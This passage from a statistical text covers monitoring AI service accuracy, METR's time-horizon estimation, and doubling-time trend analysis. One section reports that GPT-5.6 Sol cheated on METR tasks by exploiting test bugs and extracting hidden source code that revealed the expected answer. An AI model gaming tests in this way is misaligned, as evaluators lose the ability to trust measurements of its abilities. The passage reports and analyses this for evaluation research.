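Allowing for trends and for correlation between days makes the estimate less precise. Suppose there are 30 daily scores on each side of the date, with a standard deviation of two points, and accuracy appears to drop by three points. If the service had no trend and the days were independent, the standard error would be 0.52 points and the drop would be 5.8 standard errors. Fitting a separate slope on each side doubles the standard error to 1.03. If neighbouring days also have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for it with the effective-sample-size formula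 for checkpoints raises the standard error to about 1.8, and the drop is only 1.7 standard errors.

Analysts can allow for autocorrelation with Newey–West standard errors. Tschisgale and Wulff used these when they looked for a steady trend in GPT-4o's scores, and they found none. To test for a change at a particular date, analysts need to choose the date without using the scores. An analyst who picks the date with the largest drop and then fits the regression has in effect tested every date, so the usual p-value is too small.

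Even a clear jump on the right date can have another cause, such as an update to the customer's own software or to the model that grades the answers. The analyst can help rule out such causes by sending the same questions at the same times to a comparison endpoint that didn't undergo the change. The analyst then fits the regression to the difference between the two endpoints' scores, which removes anything that affects both equally.

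For example, the fault that inserted foreign characters affected Anthropic's own service but not the copies of Claude offered by Amazon and Google. A customer who tested Sonnet 4 on both Anthropic's service and Google's could have looked for a gap between the two sets of scores that opened on August 25. A problem with the customer's questions or grading would probably have affected both sets.

Subtracting a second noisy series can also increase the variance. If both series have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $r$ is above 0.5. A weakly correlated comparison endpoint can still reveal a shared disturbance, but subtracting it makes the estimated jump less precise.

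For open models, the customer can often use another provider's endpoint for comparison. The two providers' scores don't have to be equal, because a constant gap between them doesn't affect the estimated jump. Such gaps can be large. On a short mathematics test by He and colleagues, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 providers. A bigger danger is that the comparison endpoint changes at about the same time as the monitored one. Two of the eight changes in the follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues affected the same DeepSeek model at different providers, and may have been part of a wider switch to its successor. The customer can avoid this problem by running their own copy of the open model on fixed hardware and software and using it for comparison.

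## Estimating one system's time horizon: METR's task suite

Monitoring can detect a three-point fall in a service's accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to how big a job the system can handle. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures this with a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A system's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The system itself usually works several times faster than people do.

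For most of 2026, METR based its horizons on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks belong to 79 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks and take people from a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. When it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this happened for 29% of the tasks. Estimates are most common for long tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

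### From pass/fail runs to a horizon

A system usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to that system's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the probability of success on a task that takes people time $t$ as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

When $t=h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates both values separately for each system by maximizing

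$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p(t_i))\big],\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{F(i)}}}$$

where $S_i$ is the share of runs on task $i$ that succeeded and $n_{F(i)}$ is the number of tasks in its family. A task with no relatives has a weight of 1. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of ¼, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. The number of runs doesn't appear in the weight, so running one task a hundred times would not give it more influence.

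The same two values give the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals ¼. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is 12 × ¼, or 3 hours. With a slope of 0.6, it is 12 × (¼)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

| Slope | 20% horizon | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
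| 1 | 48 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours | 7 minutes |
| 0.6 | 121 hours | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds |

The formula will produce a 99% horizon for any system, but the data can't support a reliable estimate. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Kwa also warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

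The lower row of the table is close to a real case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.6. At that slope, the curve predicts 37% success on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough to show where the system would nearly always fail, and the curve at long task lengths is mostly extrapolation.

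### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws at random from the 79 task families, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task. It then recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

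Resampling families first makes the interval apply to new families of similar tasks, not just to these 228 tasks. If anything, resampling at all three levels makes the interval slightly too wide, because resampling families already includes the random variation in their tasks and runs.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is just under half the estimate, while the upper limit is more than five times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to near-saturation, meaning that the system already solves most of the suite. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

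### Alternative analyses of Claude Opus 4.6

METR did its sensitivity analysis after a mistake was found in its fitting procedure. Until March 3, 2026, the procedure included a regularization penalty on $\beta^2$, which pulled every slope towards zero. A strong system succeeds on most of the suite, and a flatter curve through those high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

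Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task, and a failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.6. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance is 98%, and a failure reduces the log-likelihood by only 4.0. A few such failures are enough to flatten the curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

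METR tried about a dozen other ways to fit the results. Some gave the curve thicker tails or a maximum success rate of 99.5%, and others dropped the logistic shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve without it and predicted the system's results on the omitted tasks. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems predicted best by squared error and by log-likelihood. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, as in partial pooling, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Separate slopes apparently add more noise than information. We calculate from METR's figures that the common slope is about 0.84. Using it reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 8 hours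 20 minutes.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |

All these values lie below the standard estimate but within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is only just inside it. The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which tasks METR included. Every resample uses the same curve and human times, so the bootstrap can't correct a bias in either.

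### Public tasks and a few influential results

Developers could in principle train on the 34 public tasks, so METR also calculated horizons from the 194 private ones. The 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10% for most systems, but fell by 40% for Opus 4.6.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the system had memorized them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems like these, and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

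The four tasks appear to be separate families in METR's data. If so, a bootstrap resample typically contains between one and eight copies of them in total, and about 1.6% of resamples contain none, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. The interval may still understate the uncertainty about a system that is unusually good at this kind of work, because the bootstrap draws the four tasks independently even though they probably test similar skills.

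### Noise in the human times

The standard analysis treats each task's human time as exact. METR compared people who completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times lie within about a factor of 3 of the true value. Averaging four people's times reduces this to about a factor of 1.7. For tasks with no measured time, 80% of the estimated times lie within a factor of 4 of the true value.

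Noise this large biases the horizon estimate as well as making it less precise. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because random error is part of what made them the longest. A system that solves a "16-hour" task may have solved one that actually takes 10 hours. Capping task times at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

METR also used simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). It added more noise to the human times, refitted the curve and measured how the horizon changed. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a little over 50% on average. METR then assumed that removing the existing noise would reverse this effect, which lowers the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. In individual simulations, the added noise raised the horizon by between 0% and 150%, so METR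 can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If somebody gives up after five hours, the task probably takes that person longer than five hours, but METR averages only the successful attempts. METR excluded failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%. Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

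Such a systematic error could arise from METR's choice of human testers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Slower testers would lengthen every system's horizon, but if they were slower by the same factor on every task, the ratios between systems would not change. The objection is therefore more serious for the claim that a system has a 12-hour horizon than for the claim that its horizon is twice another's.

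### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested on its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
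|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is a bigger difference than the choice of curve made for Opus 4.6. More runs or tasks of the same kind would not remove this difference. The result depends on what counts as success, as it did for the code that GPT-4 wrapped in formatting marks.

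Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system finishes a task within the rules. This is a reasonable target for someone who wants to use the system, but it can underestimate ability, because a system that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success errs toward overestimating ability. Excluding the runs would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to whether the system could have solved the task. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information about the horizon.

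### A difficulty for every task

The logistic curve gives two tasks of the same length the same probability of success, even if every system solves one and fails the other. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, relaxed this assumption with item response theory, a family of models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Schools and testing companies use these models to compare students who answered different questions. A hard question is one that few students answer correctly, and a student who answers many hard questions correctly gets a high ability estimate.

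Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems. In the fuller of their two new statistical models, the probability that system $j$ succeeds on task $i$ depends on the system's ability $\alpha_j$ and the task's latent difficulty $\theta_i$, a value that nobody observes directly:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\tilde p_{ij})=\alpha_j-\beta\theta_i,\qquad \theta_i=f(\log_2T_i)+\xi_{F(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

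With a single slope $\beta$ for all systems and tasks, this is a version of the Rasch model, the simplest item-response model. The function $f$ converts human time $T_i$ into expected difficulty. The random effect $\xi_{F(i)}$ makes a whole task family harder or easier than expected from its human times, and $\varepsilon_i$ does the same for a single task. Both are normally distributed, with variances that can change with task length. The systems are fixed effects.

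METR's curve in effect makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline, a smooth curve, built from joined pieces, that can bend but never decreases. METR had also tried monotone splines, but it fitted a separate one for each system, and these did no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian use one shape for all 26 systems, so they have far more data to estimate it.

To get a time horizon from this model, they average the success probability over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have. The 50% horizon is the length at which this average is one half for a new task from a new family. The system's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be higher or lower than 50%.

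### Why extra runs add little

METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's time horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, falls within that range.

If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the intraclass correlation is two thirds, the same as in the 100-item example. Six runs of one task then provide as much information about the average success rate as single runs of 1.4 tasks. Infinitely many runs would provide as much as single runs of 1.5 tasks, so the standard error would be only 4% smaller than with six runs per task. New tasks are much more useful, but METR has to write them and pay people to complete them.

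Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. They called a system's set of runs on a task unanimous if all the runs succeeded or all failed. They found that 83% of the sets were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and their success probability depended only on the system and the task's length.

Part of this excess comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which the item-response model includes in $\theta_i$. A system can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task, given the task's difficulty. To allow for this overdispersion, Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial distribution, as Luettgau and colleagues did for the GAIA tasks. Its parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same system on the same task once the task's difficulty is known. If the expected probability of success is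 50%, six runs all agree only 3% of the time when $\rho$ is zero, but 45% of the time when $\rho$ is 0.5.

Because runs are correlated, a sixth success after five others adds little information, so system–task pairs with many runs should not get much extra weight in the fit. METR's estimator already avoids giving them extra weight by using each task's success rate, and its intervals come mainly from resampling families. The 83% figure is strong evidence that runs are not independent, but it doesn't mean that METR's intervals suffer from pseudoreplication.

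The beta-binomial term treats deviations from expected performance as independent across system-task pairs, so it cannot represent a system that is unusually good at a whole type of task, as Opus 4.6 seems to be at optimization. Adding a random effect for each combination of system and task type could represent this, but four or five tasks would provide little information to estimate it.

### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

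The fitted function $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. So tasks that take people 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that improving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

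In this statistical model, the 50% horizon is the task length at which $f(\log_2T)$ equals $\alpha_j/\beta$. Where $f$ is nearly flat, a tiny change in ability changes the horizon a lot. If the slope of $f$ is a quarter of its usual value, the same uncertainty about ability makes the logarithm of the horizon four times as uncertain. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes may therefore have very similar success rates on tasks of every length.

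To check whether their models estimate horizons better, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and tested it on the fifth. They compared the results with those of the shared-slope logistic curve that had done best in METR's own test. One of their measures scores the estimated horizon directly. At the 50% level, it adds 0.5 points for every failed run on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.5 for every successful run on a longer one, so lower totals are better. At the 80% level, it adds 0.8 for each of those failures and 0.2 for each of those successes.

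Both new models had better point estimates in all 12 comparisons, which combined four measures with three ways of weighting tasks. The comparisons share the same data, so they aren't independent evidence. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so this work does little to resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

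Nguyen and Fithian claim better estimates of the horizons and a way to see where equal ratios have unequal meanings. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and their models don't use release dates. They assume, without testing, that the tasks represent the work people care about, that one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe the results, and that human time is meaningful and accurately measured. They note that even if a straight line fits well up to 30 hours, we can't infer from it what happens beyond that.

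They also plotted the estimated abilities $\alpha_j$, which after a simple rescaling were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale). METR's numbers may therefore be a good ranking of ability even where they are poor estimates of task length.

### What the tasks are a sample of

The bootstrap and the item-response model both treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population. But METR's staff designed or selected the tasks rather than drawing them from a list of real jobs, and all had to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program could check. Kwa writes that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined", and that METR mostly makes tasks that current systems can't do but might manage in a year or two, which could introduce selection bias.

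The population is therefore hypothetical, as Miller said of benchmarks in general. It consists of the tasks METR might have produced by repeating the same process. Treating tasks as exchangeable within a family and length is a reasonable way to estimate how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR selected. But the resulting interval doesn't account for differences between METR's kind of task and other kinds of work, however many tasks the suite contains.

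That difference can be much larger than the interval. According to Kwa, METR's follow-up work found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, coding agents inside the company completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours.

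In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what systems can do in real work. At 80% success, a projection based on METR's horizons was 33 times as long as the figure Naam derived from OpenAI's data. Some of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long testers new to the task take, and somebody who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Real tasks can also be ambiguous or impossible. The comparison is good evidence against applying METR's horizon to a company's internal work, but it doesn't show that METR measured success on its own tasks incorrectly.

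METR's researchers are cautious about their own intervals. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In METR's sensitivity analysis, the main source of uncertainty was the choice of tasks, not the choice of curve.

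As in the six-model test, pairing makes comparisons between systems somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR resamples tasks independently for each system, so its published intervals don't use the pairing. An analyst could get a paired interval for the ratio of two systems' horizons by repeatedly drawing a set of task families, refitting both systems' curves on that set and recording the ratio. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

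METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help determine where strong systems start to fail. But they also change the task population, so the same system can have a different horizon on the new suite than on the old one. For one of the new tasks, AI systems designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A statistical model for such tasks therefore needs both a grader term and a task term.

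## Trends across successive releases: doubling times and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters care less about one system's horizon than about how fast horizons grow across releases. Each release is one data point for estimating that growth rate. METR has measured only a few dozen systems, so the sample is small no matter how many tasks each system attempted.

### Regressing the horizon on release date

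METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. If system $j$ came out at time $t_j$, in years, and has a 50% horizon of $h_j$, then

$$\log_2 h_j=a+b\,t_j+u_j$$

The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is $365/b$ days. The residual $u_j$ combines the error in measuring the horizon with the system's real lead or lag relative to the trend.

The slope depends heavily on which years the analyst includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows, on an old suite of 170 tasks and a new one of 228:

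| Releases since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

These three estimates aren't independent, because the newest systems appear in every window, but they lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. Growth from there at the three rates gives about 22, 45 or 124 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra calculated from the long-run rate that the best horizon would be just under 20 hours by then. A month after making her own forecasts for the year, she already considered them much too conservative.

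Fitting a trend over a long window averages over any change of pace, but a short window leaves little data. If releases come at a steady rate, halving the window multiplies the standard error of the slope by about 2.8, because half as many points span half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six data points.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR moved to a new task suite, the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new estimate lies inside the old interval, but METR warns that the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might show, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution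 of difficulty. It didn't re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 197-day doubling time combines old and new measurements. METR's later correction to its curve fitting made little difference to the trend. Poleg gives METR's more recent doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

Time horizons can grow at different rates for other kinds of task. A June 2026 study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning estimated a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691. That interval includes METR's long-run estimate of 197 days but not its estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The study is therefore some evidence of slower growth than METR's recent trend, but its interval is wide, ranging from about two doublings a year to about one every two years.

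### Exponential, faster or slower

Exponential growth in the horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But both alternatives are extreme, and a slight bend in the line is much harder to rule out.

An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data tested for such a bend. It used an item-response model in which each task's difficulty varies around a straight line in log human time, and each system's ability varies around a curve in release date. Estimating these together carries the uncertainty about each system through to the trend. The reanalysis compared four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with an average squared error of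 0.067 in the predicted probabilities, but they gave very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three always did eventually.

The near-tie between the four curves is weaker evidence than it looks. The author compared the curves by estimating how accurately each would predict left-out results. If results were left out one at a time, as is usual, the system's other results already determine its estimated ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. A METR researcher replied that older systems would count against the alternatives to the straight line. The author added those systems, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

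An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second definition gives shorter horizons, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. In the reanalysis, the two differed by roughly a factor of ten. Barry, a statistician who works with METR and had built a similar model, agreed that the second definition is correct. However, his own 80% horizons were about twice METR's, while those in the reanalysis were far lower. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. This disagreement affects the height of the trend line more than its slope.

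A better test of a curve is how well it forecasts later releases. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this test to eight curves on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. For the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and Epoch's own general index, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the growth rate precisely. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives systems five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year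 of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

Even a slight bend in the trend can greatly change a long forecast. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures forecasting model, which sets how much easier each successive doubling gets, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

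Most benchmarks have no human times, and they go out of date quickly because new systems soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

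Systems evaluated on several benchmarks make it possible to compare systems that have no benchmark in common. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and system A scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. On the log-odds scale these scores are 1 and −1, so Y is two units harder than X. If system B scores 50% on X and system C scores 50% on Y, then C is two units more capable than B. But if a formatting fault lowered A's log-odds on Y by one unit, Y would seem one unit too hard, and C's estimated capability would be one unit too high. The same error would affect every other system whose only link to the scale is Y.

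The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The index's equation was fitted by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. The fit used each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. A single capability number also hides differences between developers. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified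 and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Changing the mix of benchmarks can therefore raise or lower the index scores of all of one developer's systems together.

### The break in April 2024

In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the data cover 149 systems released from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 that had the highest score so far when they came out, and fitted two line segments that meet at a break date $\tau$:

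$$C(t)=a+b_1t+(b_2-b_1)\max(0,\,t-\tau)+u$$

Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint $\tau$ and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, April 8, 2024. The slope rises at that date from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for this factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

The two-segment model has an Akaike information criterion of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for a single line. Epoch converts this difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. With only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction penalizes the extra parameters more heavily, and we calculate that it reduces the ratio to between 2 and 4, depending on whether the residual variance counts as a parameter. The criterion also makes no special allowance for the search over 5,000 dates.

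Epoch then resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the two-segment model did better on this criterion in 90% of the resamples. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two systems, but it can't rule out a chance bend, because resampling data that contain one will usually reproduce it. A better check is to simulate histories in which progress never speeds up. When Ho and colleagues did this with an earlier version of the method, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

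The size of the speed-up also depends on where the series starts. Four of the six points before the break fall within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119. It then rose by about 4 points a year until February 2024. An analyst who started with GPT-4 in March 2023 would see almost no progress for a year and then a very sharp acceleration.

The date is puzzling because OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the whole 90% interval. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection for METR's data, where a piecewise fit puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, although Epoch's fit to METR's horizons puts it in October. The early dates may be partly due to the requirement that the two segments meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a continuous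 line can only fit the jump by bending early. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and other models are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and, if extended backwards, cross in early February. A real change in September could therefore look like a bend seven months earlier.

But reasoning can't explain all of the acceleration. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, the highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus's release in February 2024, and by 11 points in the year after. Either progress had already sped up without reasoning, or GPT-4 had been so far ahead that other models needed a year to catch up.

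The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent measures would be. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises this objection, arguing that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's units, so a common measurement artefact could explain both accelerations. Stretching one part of the scale would keep every system in the same order but could create or remove a bend in the trend.

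METR measures horizons in units of time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can raise the horizon quickly in that range. In the METR data that Epoch AI lists, the best horizon rose from about 9 minutes in April 2024 to 30 minutes in October, so this effect may have exaggerated the speed-up. It can't account for the growth from 30 minutes to almost five hours over the next 13 months.

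### Errors that systems share

Ordinary regression treats the residuals as independent, but METR tests its systems on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI systems relative to their human times, every estimated horizon will be too long.

METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two either way. If the errors of two systems have correlation $r$, the interval for the ratio of their horizons extends by a factor of

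$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

With independent errors, this is about 2.7. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.6.

Whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor test of whether their horizons differ. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* relies on this test when it objects that METR can't distinguish Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4. In the data that Epoch lists, their horizons are 18.7 minutes (9.5 to 34.4) and 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 9.7), a ratio of 3.5. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 9 if the errors are independent and from 2.3 to 5.3 if their correlation is 0.8, so it excludes 1 in both cases.

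Shared errors can make a trend either more or less precise than independent ones. An error that affects every system equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that affects only neighbouring systems can tilt the line. For example, suppose that ten systems are evenly spaced over two years, each with a factor-of-two interval, and the fitted doubling time is 89 days:

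| Errors in the ten horizons | Standard error of the slope, relative to independence | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.8 between every pair | 0.45 | 84–94 days |
| Independent | 1 | 79–101 days |
| Correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, fading with distance | 1.41 | 76–107 days |

METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. The estimates for strong systems depend on the long tasks, and those for weak systems depend on the short ones. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data had only 14 tasks. The peculiarities of those tasks affected the estimates for a whole year of releases together.

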